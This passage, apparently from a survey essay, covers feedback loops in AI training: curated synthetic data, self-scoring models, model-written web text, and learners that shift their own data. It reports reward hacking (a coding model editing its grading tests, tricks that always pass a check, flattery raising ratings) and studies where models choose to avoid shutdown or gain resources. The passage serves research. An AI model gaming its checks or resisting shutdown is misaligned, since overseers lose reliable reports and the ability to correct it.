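The reinforcement learner found outputs that earned high rewards but were not valid uses of the calculator. Its low score is partly due to the reward, which came from a language model that could not distinguish good rationales from bad ones. The experiment therefore shows the risk of maximising a flawed reward, but doesn't show that posterior sampling would beat reinforcement learning if the reward came from a reliable answer check.

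As an optional further step, the method retrains the frozen copy on the sampled rationales, so the training target is no longer fixed. In a test on classifying film-review sentences as factual or subjective, one such step raised accuracy from 71.4% to 75.2% with 10 labelled examples, but lowered it from 81.1% to 78.7% with 20. Alternating the two steps is a standard statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation. If the procedure changes only the probabilities of rationales A, B and C, each repetition is exactly one more round of filtering. Repeated filtering is therefore a recognised way to find the model that makes the recorded answers most probable, which is a different aim from computing a posterior.

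### People as the filter

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user can request a larger version of a favourite. JourneyDB, a public training set, contains only pictures that users enlarged. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when each generation of a model trains on outputs that users selected in this way.

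They give each output x a preference score r(x). A user who sees K outputs picks the one with score r(x) with probability e^{r(x)} divided by the sum of e^r over all K. If the next model fits the chosen outputs perfectly, its probabilities are

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · E[K e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + Σ e^{r(xⱼ)})],

where E averages over the other K − 1 outputs xⱼ. When K is large, the denominator is close to K times the average of e^r, so the factor approaches e^{r(x)}/E[e^r]. This is the formula for filtered rationales again, with weight w = e^r, and after t rounds

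pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x)e^{t r(x)}.

The same expression gives the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximizes the average score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. That distribution is proportional to p₀(x)e^{r(x)/β}. With many candidates per choice, t rounds of curation therefore have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t, so each round weakens the implied penalty. No one has to compute a score or set up a reward.

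Slight preferences accumulate over repeated rounds of selection and retraining. Suppose a model produces two styles of picture equally often, and their scores differ by 0.1. A user who sees one of each picks the favoured style 52.5% of the time. After 50 rounds with many candidates per choice, the odds in favour of that style are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. With only two candidates they are about 13 to 1, because many pairs show the same style twice. In the limit of many candidates, the average of e^r, where r is the score, rises in each round by its variance divided by its mean, so the process stops only when all remaining outputs have the same score.

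Ferbach and colleagues tried this with small photographs of ten kinds of object, generating 50,000 pictures per round and keeping 2,500. When they scored each picture by a classifier's probability that it showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate within ten rounds. They then scored each picture by the highest probability the classifier gave to any class. The ten classes still became unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

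Real data stop the preference from compounding. Suppose a share s of each training set consists of curated outputs and the rest is real. Choosing one of K candidates can never multiply an output's probability by more than K. If m is the largest ratio between an output's probability under the model and its probability in the real data, then

mₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − s) + sK mₜ.

If s is below 1/K, the ratio cannot exceed (1 − s)/(1 − sK). With four pictures per choice and 20% curated data, no kind of picture can become more than four times as common as it is in the real data. The logarithm of this limit is the bound that Ferbach and colleagues prove for the KL divergence. In the example with two styles and many candidates, the favoured style settles at about 52.5% if half the data are real and about 69% if a tenth are, and it approaches 100% if none are.

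### When curators disagree

The theory so far assumes a single, fixed set of preferences. Two papers by the same research group consider curators with different preferences. Their results differ because they combine the curators' choices differently.

Suppose a model initially produces outputs X, Y and Z equally often. Its owner keeps them with probabilities 1, 0.1 and 0.5, and the public keeps them with probabilities 0.1, 1 and 0.5. If a coin toss decides who filters each output, the probabilities average to 0.55, 0.55 and 0.5. Over repeated rounds of retraining, X and Y survive in equal shares and the compromise Z disappears. If every output has to pass both filters, the probabilities multiply to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25, and only Z survives.

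Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study the version in which the group that selects is chosen at random. When neither group much likes the other's favourites, the model settles on a mixture in which each group's share is close to how often it selects. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), the owner filters first and the public second. If there are outputs that both rank highest, only those survive. If the owner and public agree completely, the model loses variety exponentially fast.

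When the owner's and the public's preferences are opposed, *The Alignment Game* concludes that the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them. This seems to follow from the paper's setup, in which the owner's selection trains the next model directly, while the public's choices join the dataset afterwards. Simply multiplying the two sides' preferences would treat them alike and, in the example, would leave Z, which is neither side's favourite.

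### Hostile users, interacting models and changing tastes

A company could pay people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analyse this with a fraction φ of malicious users whose score is r̃. When users choose among many candidates, the average of e^r, which measures how much genuine users like the outputs, changes in each round by

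(1 − φ) Var(e^r)/E[e^r] + φ Cov(e^r, e^r̃)/E[e^r̃].

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative when the malicious users tend to pick what genuine users dislike. If preferences are weak and the malicious users have exactly opposite tastes, they need to be about half of all users to stop the improvement, or a fifth if their preferences are four times as strong as those of genuine users.

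Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence, because there is no longer a guarantee that the model will please users more than the real data do. But the limit of (1 − s)/(1 − sK) holds for any method of choosing among K candidates, even a malicious one. Enough real data therefore limits how far attackers can move a model, though it can't ensure that the model moves in the right direction.

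Curation can also backfire when models train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with two image models, in which the researchers used a simulated preference for warm colours to curate one model's outputs and a preference for cool colours to curate the other's. They then raised the curated share of the warm model's data from 50% to 60%. Its pictures scored higher for warmth when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lower in a setting with a larger share, because more of the extra curated pictures reflected the opposite preference. The paper also shows that the effect can reverse even when the extra data favour the intended preference, since a change in one model affects the other, whose outputs then affect the first.

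Users' tastes can change as well. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, simulated preferences move slightly towards the model's average output after each round. Without real data, any kind of output with a large enough initial advantage can come to dominate. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the model's output rose from about 10% to over 95% after 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, the model moved towards cats instead. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

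The paper proves that, with enough real data, training reaches the same outcome from any starting point. The simulated users' preferences are so sharp that the proof would cover this experiment only if the synthetic share were below about one in ten billion, so the evidence that 10% is safe comes from the experiment itself. Which real data are added also matters. When the training set was half synthetic and half evenly balanced real pictures, four classes that the researchers wanted to protect all fell below their 8% target. When the real pictures were chosen to favour scarce classes, all four stayed above the target even with 67% synthetic data.

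### Self-judging models and outside checks

Where no recorded answers exist, Zelikman and colleagues suggest using the majority answer among many attempts as a substitute for the true one. A softer version of this filter keeps each answer with a probability equal to the model's probability of giving it. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Each round of filtering and retraining squares the odds of the first answer, which rise from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.1 and then 25.6. After three rounds, the model gives the first answer 96% of the time, whether or not it is right. This improves accuracy on questions where the answer the model initially gives most often is correct, and makes errors more frequent on the others.

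Models also score their own outputs too highly. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six language models revise their own outputs up to ten times, and accepted a revision only if the model itself scored it higher. A human annotator scored the Yoruba-to-English translations on the same scale, which runs from −25 to 0 (perfect). GPT-4's scores were too high by 8.1 points at the start and by 14.6 points after ten rounds. Gemini's error grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The annotator found no measurable improvement in the translations. GPT-4 and the annotator both initially gave −11 to one of GPT-4's sentences, about diabetic mice. Two revisions later, GPT-4 scored it 0, while the annotator still gave it −11.

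A single annotator checked 50 translations, the models are old, and no model was retrained. But a developer who used these scores as a filter would have kept the revisions and trained the next model to write more like them. Xu and colleagues found that larger models were less biased and that accurate external feedback led to real improvement.

Outside checks include calculators, software tests and programs that verify mathematical proofs. Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and half of a model's solutions are correct. One round of filtering raises the correct share to 90%, and a second raises it to 99%. This assumes that all wrong solutions are equally likely to pass. Now suppose that one solution in a thousand uses a trick that always passes the check, and the rest are correct and pass 95% of the time. The ratio of trick solutions to correct ones grows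 by about 5% each round, so after about 135 rounds the two are equally common. An imperfect check can therefore work for a few rounds of filtering but fail under prolonged optimisation. By the equivalence with RLHF, a penalty of β = 0.01 shifts a model as far as 100 rounds of filtering.

### Which filters make training consequence-dependent

The weight w(r) has the same role in every filtered loop, but it can come from a recorded answer, a reader's approval, or something that happens after the output is released.

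The first kind of filter is arguably just inference, because the answer was in the dataset before the model wrote anything, and no rationale can change it. The last column of the table of rationales is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. Raising it lowers the log loss on fixed data, as ordinary training does. Although the filter rewards a rationale for its consequence, the answer that follows it, both are parts of the same output, and nobody has to read or act on either for the filter to work. Repeated filtering makes a model overconfident about why an answer is right because it counts the same record several times, not because the model's output influences the record.

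That case depends on the record staying fixed. If a coding model can edit the tests that grade it, it can earn the same reward by changing the tests as by writing a correct program, and training will favour whichever is easier to find.

Approval is harder to classify. A frozen judge model's approval depends only on the text. Ferbach and colleagues treat human users the same way, assuming they score outputs by a fixed function r. But a text can change what its reader believes about the subject, so a persuasive error may win approval. Training on human approval is consequence-dependent to the extent that outputs pass the filter by changing what the reader believes. The slow change of tastes in the co-evolution study does not add to this dependence, because each round fits only the current choices and no step favours a picture for its effect on later preferences.

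Developers who use RLHF often retrain their reward model, which predicts human ratings, on the latest outputs of the model they are training. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) split the full gradient of the reward into a part that treats the reward model as fixed and a part, which they call parameter steering, that accounts for how current outputs will change the reward model when it is retrained. Standard practice ignores the second part, and they argue that it should not.

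For example, suppose a reward model can measure only the length of an answer. Half of a model's long answers are thorough and worth 1, and half are padded and worth 0, so the reward model learns to give every long answer 0.5. If that score is held fixed, thorough and padded answers get the same reward, and training does not encourage thoroughness. If steering is included, training favours thorough answers because writing more of them raises the score that all long answers will receive after the next retraining. Gauthier and colleagues report that a method based on this idea prevented low-quality, high-reward outputs from becoming dominant in a billion-parameter language model.

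The method is consequence-dependent by design, and the example works because the ratings are accurate. If flattery raised the ratings, the same term would favour flattery for its effect on the future reward model. The case for steering therefore depends on how well the raters resist influence.

The third kind of filter keeps outputs that had a certain result after release, such as advertisements that sold the product, posts that people shared, or forecasts that came true. Suppose the petrol agency's model now makes a public forecast each week, either that the stations will run dry or that they won't, with equal probability. The stations run dry in 40% of weeks without a warning and in 90% of weeks with one, because the warning causes panic buying.

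If the agency tests the announcements against records from weeks when it published nothing, 40% of warnings and 60% of reassurances match the outcome. One round of filtering leaves 40% warnings, which is the true frequency of shortages. If the agency instead publishes each announcement and keeps the ones that come true, 90% of warnings and 60% of reassurances pass. Warnings then make up 60% of the announcements after one round and 98% after ten, and the stations run dry in most weeks. The agency can use the same program to compare announcements with outcomes in both cases, which differ only in whether the outcome was settled before publication.

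## Web text written by models and about models

Web crawlers collect whatever people publish, so nobody chooses which model outputs enter the next training set. The collected text includes what people and models write about AI, and a language model trained on those descriptions may come to behave as described.

### How much of the web models write

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 of the share of web text written by models run from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers counted different things. Visokay, Pan and colleagues made the most careful estimate for the web as a whole in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They ran one AI-text detector on every page and a second, based on a different principle, on pages with English text.

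Detectors make two kinds of error, and the researchers corrected for both. Language models wrote very little web text before 2022, so a flag on an older page is almost always a mistake, and the older pages give the false-positive rate f. Texts of known origin give the sensitivity s, the share of machine writing that a detector catches. If a detector flags a share F of pages, the true share is about

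(F − f)/(s − f).

For English pages, the main detector had a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of about 72%, so if it flagged 25% of pages, the true share would be about 30%. The full method combines both detectors and lets the error rates vary with the type of page. The corrected estimate is that about 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. This share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The estimate for other languages is less certain, because the detector caught only 36% of machine-written text in those languages in tests.

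In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same main detector on 10,000 English pages from July 2026 and flagged only 10%. Detector error explains little of the gap. With about 1% false positives and the same sensitivity, the formula raises 10% to 13%, still well below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues report for English-only pages. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, extracted the text differently and set their own detection threshold. These differences may explain the rest of the gap.

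The share of text flagged as model-written is higher among new pages. In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though Pew notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the longest paragraph in the earliest Internet Archive copy of each sampled website. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's count of new articles and lists. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) instead classified whole sites, using 15 pages from each. Its method wrongly flags only 0.12% of human-written sites but misses text from the newest models, so its figure is a lower bound.

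| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, uncorrected | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
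| Axios | New English articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with mostly AI-written prose | January to July 2026 | At least 21% |

None of these figures is the share of a training set, because developers discard most of what a crawler collects. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, describes typical filtering steps. Most of the model's pretraining text came from Common Crawl, after filters removed blocklisted addresses, very short or long documents, repetitive text, boilerplate and pages not in English. These filters test a page's form, so fluent machine text can pass them.

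Filters for training data sometimes let nonsense through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines pages of random word sequences that site owners generate to trap crawlers. Two crawls captured 36 of these pages, and FineWeb, a public training corpus, kept one of them among its 443 million documents from those crawls. FineWeb's language filter rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran an AI-text detector on two filtered training corpora, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated probability of AI text was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. These results establish that the share of AI text grew, although uncorrected detector scores are a poor guide to its exact size. In their count, He and Govindan kept only pages that passed a quality filter designed for training data, so the machine-written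 sites they found are full of pages that such a filter would accept.

### Nurses, doctors and calibration

Before ChatGPT's release, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out in *Data Feedback Loops* when the feedback loop created by training on scraped model outputs stays stable. In their example, a model labels photographs of female healthcare workers, and the pictures don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. Two thirds of the human labels are "nurse". Users label new photographs with the model and post them online, and the developer later collects them to train the next version.

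Suppose a dataset starts with 300 photographs, 200 labelled nurse and 100 labelled doctor, and each round adds 300 more that the model has labelled. If the model always outputs the more likely label, it labels every new photograph nurse, and the share labelled nurse rises to 83% after one round, 89% after two and 97% after ten, approaching 100%. If the model instead samples labels at the rate it learned, it adds about 200 nurses and 100 doctors each round, and the share typically settles within about two percentage points of two thirds.

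A developer choosing between the two models on accuracy would pick the first, even though it distorts the data, because it is right on about 67% of the original photographs and the sampler is right on about 56%.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated, with error δ, if its models reproduce a given bias in their training data to within δ on average, however people have labelled the same inputs. Suppose each round adds m human-labelled examples and k model-labelled ones. They prove that the model's bias then never strays from the human level by more than

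δ(m + k)/m.

The bound follows from a short calculation. Let b be the excess bias in the data once the loop has settled. The model's excess bias is at most b + δ, and the model supplies a fraction k/(m + k) of new examples, so in the worst case b = k(b + δ)/(m + k). Solving for b gives kδ/m, and adding δ gives the bound. With δ = 0.02, the limit is 4 points if people label half the new examples and 10 points if they label a fifth, and there is no limit if they label none.

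Their experiments mostly followed this pattern. In a set of small pictures, half of them dogs, the share the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the model labelled 80% of new examples. These classifiers always output their top label, but networks that fit their training data very closely tend to behave like samplers when they are uncertain. The results were very different for photographs of activities such as cooking. People had labelled about 70% of the subjects as female, but the first model predicted female 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. It reached 95% even when people labelled half the new photographs.

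Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences, with the model writing 80% of the new completions. They compared beam search with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set that holds 90% of the probability, and measured repetition by counting quotation marks. After 13 rounds, the average number per completion had risen from 2.5 to 5.7 under beam search, which exceeded the theorem's limit, and from 0.4 to 0.6 under nucleus sampling. Training the model for five times as long, so that it overfitted, cut the final beam-search average to 0.8. But it also raised perplexity on new text from 32 to 599, so overfitting is useful for testing the theory but is not a good remedy.

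Current chatbots sample their answers, but this does not make them calibrated. Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. At T = 0.5, odds of 2 to 1 for "nurse" become 4 to 1, and the model outputs "nurse" 80% of the time. Nucleus sampling does not change odds of 2 to 1, but if the model gives "nurse" a probability of 92%, "doctor" never appears.

Post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, is a bigger departure because it is meant to make outputs differ from ordinary web text. In the formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a score advantage of 0.1 with a penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by e, which raises the share of "nurse" from 67% to 84% in one generation. If each new generation gets the same post-training and people write half the new labels, the share settles at about 79% in the data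 and about 91% in the model's outputs.

AI-written websites seem to differ from other sites on some measures. Dolezal and colleagues found that they were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, and that their average score for positive sentiment was 0.70, against 0.34 for the rest. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either factual errors or uniform style. People may prefer to use models for cheerful commercial pages, so these gaps may reflect users' choices as well as the models' tendencies. In the bound, the measured share of AI text determines the factor (m + k)/m, which is about 1.5 if models write 35% of new text and 2 if they write half.

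### Descriptions of AI that come true

A language model learns how AI systems are likely to behave from research papers, news, science fiction and other text about them in its corpus. When a developer prompts it to answer as an AI assistant, it predicts what such an assistant would do, and that prediction is the assistant's actual behavior. A description of AI can therefore become true because a model was trained on it.

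Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The basic recipe was 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text. They used four versions of the data:

- the ordinary text, unfiltered
- the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the web data
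- the ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs, which act against their developers' intentions, making up about 1% of tokens
- the ordinary text plus a similar amount about AIs that face the same temptations and behave well

Other language models wrote the added documents as news stories, papers, lectures and fiction. The researchers then gave each trained model 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. The misaligned action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The added documents covered situations like 2,671 of these scenarios. The researchers left the other 1,503 without matching documents to test whether any effect would generalise. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

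| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for the aligned action, and the model with misaligned examples had no clear preference. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that aligned examples help than that misaligned ones harm. The drop from 40% to 6% on unmatched questions is the strongest result, because the model could not have learned those answers from documents about the same scenarios. Removing discussion of AI also helped, which suggests ordinary web text pushes models somewhat towards misaligned choices.

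Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with aligned examples chose it 9% of the time. The model with misaligned examples also chose it less often than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but the harm persisted when they added such documents only late in training. Aligned examples also worked when added only in a final billion tokens, giving 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The models with aligned examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

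There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. The study used roughly 2,800 specially written documents for each matched question, so its descriptions of AI were more concentrated than those on the web. The researchers trained each version once and tested it by having it choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in a real system. The main corpus, DCLM, also stops in 2022, as Thomas and colleagues note, so it contains almost nothing about how chatbots have behaved since.

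The experiment also tests only half of the loop. It shows that documents about AI can change a model's choices, but those documents did not describe what any earlier model had done. Testing the whole loop would require publishing one model's transcripts, training successors with and without them, and comparing the successors' behaviour.

A simple model gives an idea of what the whole loop could do. Suppose a share s of what the web says about AI accurately reports how models behave. The rest is speculation and fiction, which describes misbehaviour at a fixed rate h, whatever models do. If each new model misbehaves at the rate x that it finds in its training text, the loop settles where

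x = (1 − s)h + sx,

and this gives x = h for any s below 1. Accurate reporting never corrects the speculation. Even if 90% of accounts are accurate, models eventually behave as the other 10% describe, and the accurate reports only slow the approach.

Post-training makes the prediction only partly self-fulfilling. If it cuts misbehaviour to a fraction c of the learned rate, the text settles at x = (1 − s)h/(1 − sc). With h = 0.4, s = 0.5 and c = 0.75, web text describes AIs misbehaving 32% of the time, and models misbehave 24% of the time. Both figures are below the speculative rate h of 40%, but models would not misbehave at all if h were zero.

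### Many models and one corpus

The nurse example had a single model, but a web crawl mixes text from many. Mixing helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error on some question is a shared part c plus an independent part with mean zero and variance v. Averaging over K equally common models leaves an expected squared error of c² + v/K, so adding models reduces only the errors they do not share.

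Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each round they pooled and shuffled all the text the copies generated, then divided it equally among them for retraining. A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over ten rounds, perplexity on real text was lowest with four models, and over 20 rounds it was lowest with more than four. The advantage of having several models grew with model size, and it remained when a tenth of each round's data was real.

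Splitting the data also means that each of the 16 models trains on a sixteenth as much text per round, so part of the slower decline may come from lighter training rather than diversity. The copies differed only in the text they received, whereas Hodel and West cite research showing that today's large models produce broadly similar outputs. The formula represents that similarity as c, which adding more models would not reduce.

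*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) found a smaller benefit. In experiments with GPT-2 and a fixed amount of text, training on wholly synthetic data from several sources instead of one improved perplexity by about 2 points, a barely statistically significant difference. The benefit disappeared when half the data were real. The two studies are compatible if diversity matters mainly when real text is scarce.

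Wang also borrows a model from the study of epidemics. Contaminated models infect corpora at a rate β_D, contaminated corpora infect models at a rate β_M, and clean-up (γ) and turnover (μ) remove contamination from each. It persists if

R₀ = √(β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)])

is greater than 1. Wang's main scenario gives 2.62, but the inputs are rough. The clean-up rate for corpora, for example, multiplies a detection rate of about 85% by an estimate that 12% of platforms use detection. The optimistic scenario gives 1.10, so slightly different guesses would reverse the conclusion. The formula is more useful for its structure: because the two clean-up terms multiply, cleaning either the corpora or the models can bring R₀ below 1.

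### Whether reposting is a filter

Model outputs clearly become training targets for later models through the web. Crawls rarely record who wrote a page, so an invented claim about AI becomes a target in the same way as an accurate report. Detecting or dating model text afterwards is a separate problem. It is less clear whether anything in this loop favours some outputs because of the effects they have.

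Models trained on web pages sampled at random could drift like the ones in the nurse example, even though no step rewarded them for it. But people choose what to publish and share, and each repost gives a crawler another copy to find. Unless there is enough human text, a small advantage in copies can compound over generations, as it does when users pick their favourite pictures. Developers can remove exact duplicates, but paraphrases and imitations of popular texts are harder to remove.

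Reposting therefore filters text by what happened after its release, and training on reposted text is consequence-dependent to that extent, even if the developer only meant to collect text. The connection is looser than in the petrol agency's case, because reposting favours what people like to share, which need not make later text easier to predict.

Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most heavily linked domains and 27.5% of pages from the least linked, so a crawler that favours well-linked sites currently collects less of it. Chatbots that search the web may instead favour AI-generated pages. *RAG Collapse* (2026) classifies 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. If people draw on those cited pages to write new ones, some of the AI text can also enter the corpus through the new pages.

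Reposting matters most for descriptions of AI, because people probably share a transcript in which a model resists being shut down more often than one in which it complies. Suppose models misbehave in 24% of published transcripts, and people repost those twice as often as the rest. Transcripts showing misbehaviour then make up about 39% of the copies a crawler finds, and the next model is trained on those copies in that proportion, even though every transcript is genuine.

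## A test of whether a learner will make its own future targets easier

Developers often select models deliberately, by training several and keeping the one that scores best, whereas reposting selects training data by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small environments to test whether choosing models this way can produce learners that make their own future data easier to predict.

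Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. Suppose a news site's recommender correctly predicts which article a reader will click 90% of the time for half of the readers and 50% of the time for the other half. Its overall accuracy is 70%. It could improve by learning more about the less predictable readers, but it could also reach 90% by showing articles that drive them away. Some shifts are welcome. For example, a collision alarm is meant to make its own predictions false by getting drivers to brake in time.

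### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, as losing the unpredictable readers would. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues an incentive if it does behave that way. It may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive because of too little data or bad luck.

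For example, any classifier would score better if it memorised the answers to its test set. That incentive is always present, but developers hide it from the classifier by keeping the test set out of training.

Hiding an incentive from a learner does not prevent the behaviour, since a recommender can still drive readers away by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to giving a learner an incentive to keep people's preferences fixed, because preferences also change when people hear good arguments.

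### Two targets and a switch

The supervised test has no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and the loss is the squared error. The value of y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The value of y₁ also has mean 0, but its variance is σ² in the noisy state and zero in the quiet state. The learner is not given the state. If it predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next step is quiet, and otherwise the next step is noisy.

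A learner that fits honestly predicts 0 for both numbers, because their mean is 0 in either state. The table gives the expected squared errors when σ² = 1 and the learner always predicts 0 for y₁. A prediction listed as 0.5 is slightly above 0.5.

| Last prediction for y₂ | Current prediction for y₂ | Error on y₁ | Error on y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
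| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whatever the learner predicted last time, predicting 0 now lowers its current loss by 0.25 compared with predicting just above 0.5. But a learner that always predicts just above 0.5 has a loss of 1.25 per step, while an honest one has a loss of 2. The false prediction is therefore close to performatively optimal, and it has a lower loss than the honest one whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

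Ordinary gradient descent moves the prediction for y₂ towards recent values of y₂, which average 0. Adding the gradient of influence would not change this for a learner that starts at 0, because the state switches abruptly at 0.5 and a small change in the prediction affects the data only at that threshold. A method that compares the scores of whole learners doesn't need a gradient, so it can find the advantage if any learner's prediction crosses the threshold.

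### Copying the better learners

Population-based training is such a method. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune training settings during training, and applied it to machine translation among other tasks. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) used it for a speech synthesis model.

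In the version that Krueger and colleagues tested, many learners train in parallel. After each interval of T updates, the method scores every learner by its ordinary loss at the last update and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It then randomly perturbs every learner's learning rate.

Plain gradient descent passed the test, with predictions for y₂ staying near 0. Under population-based training, learners often failed by predicting more than 0.5, even though the loss and gradient updates were the same. They failed more often in larger populations and with shorter intervals.

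A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each update moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the latest value of y₂. The prediction then varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/3, and exceeds the threshold of 0.5 about 7% of the time. At any given moment, the chance that at least one learner is above the threshold is about 50% in a population of 10 and nearly 100% in a population of 100. Frequent copying lets a deviation spread before gradient descent undoes it. On average, a prediction of 0.7 falls to 0.56 after one update, which is still above the threshold, but to about 0.08 after ten.

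### Playing against one's own past

In the second test, a learner repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward at each step.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defection always earns 0.5 more now and lowers the next step's reward by 1. The researchers trained the learner by reinforcement learning on the current reward alone, so they wanted it to defect. It defected under plain training, but large populations of learners with frequent copying often learned to cooperate.

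One explanation is that the outer comparison covers a longer period than each update does. To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second reinforcement learner that maximised the total reward over T steps. Over that period, switching from constant defection to constant cooperation loses T/2 in reward and gains T − 1, for a net loss of 0.5 when T = 1 and a net gain of 4 when T = 10. As expected, this outer learner produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1.

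Population-based training could produce cooperation even when T = 1, so a longer period can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also propose that cooperation arises because a learner's current policy is correlated with its past policy. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step, so it tends to have a good score.

In their example, five agents always cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, so the method copies it over another agent. At the next step, the new defector earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5 because it had defected the step before. After that, both defectors earn −0.5 while the cooperators still earn 0, and within a few steps copies of the cooperators replace the defectors. The outcome can depend on the starting mix, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 at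 first and the method overwrites it immediately.

Correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning, in the short-sighted form used here, estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defection would average 0 and cooperation −0.5. But the learner mostly repeats its previous action, so most of its data come from defection after defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. Cooperation can therefore get the higher estimate. This is the same error as in the example of the prize and the frog, where a model treated its own choice as evidence about a hidden state.

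Ten of 30 Q-learners came to cooperate most of the time. In those runs, the estimates for both actions hovered around −0.07. Occasional defections raised the estimate for defection until the learner switched to defecting, and repeated defection lowered it again. These failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but they occurred only when the learner started with an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and an initial state that counted as cooperation. Without these starting conditions, every learner defected. The result shows that a short-sighted objective does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little indication of how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

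### Rotating the learners

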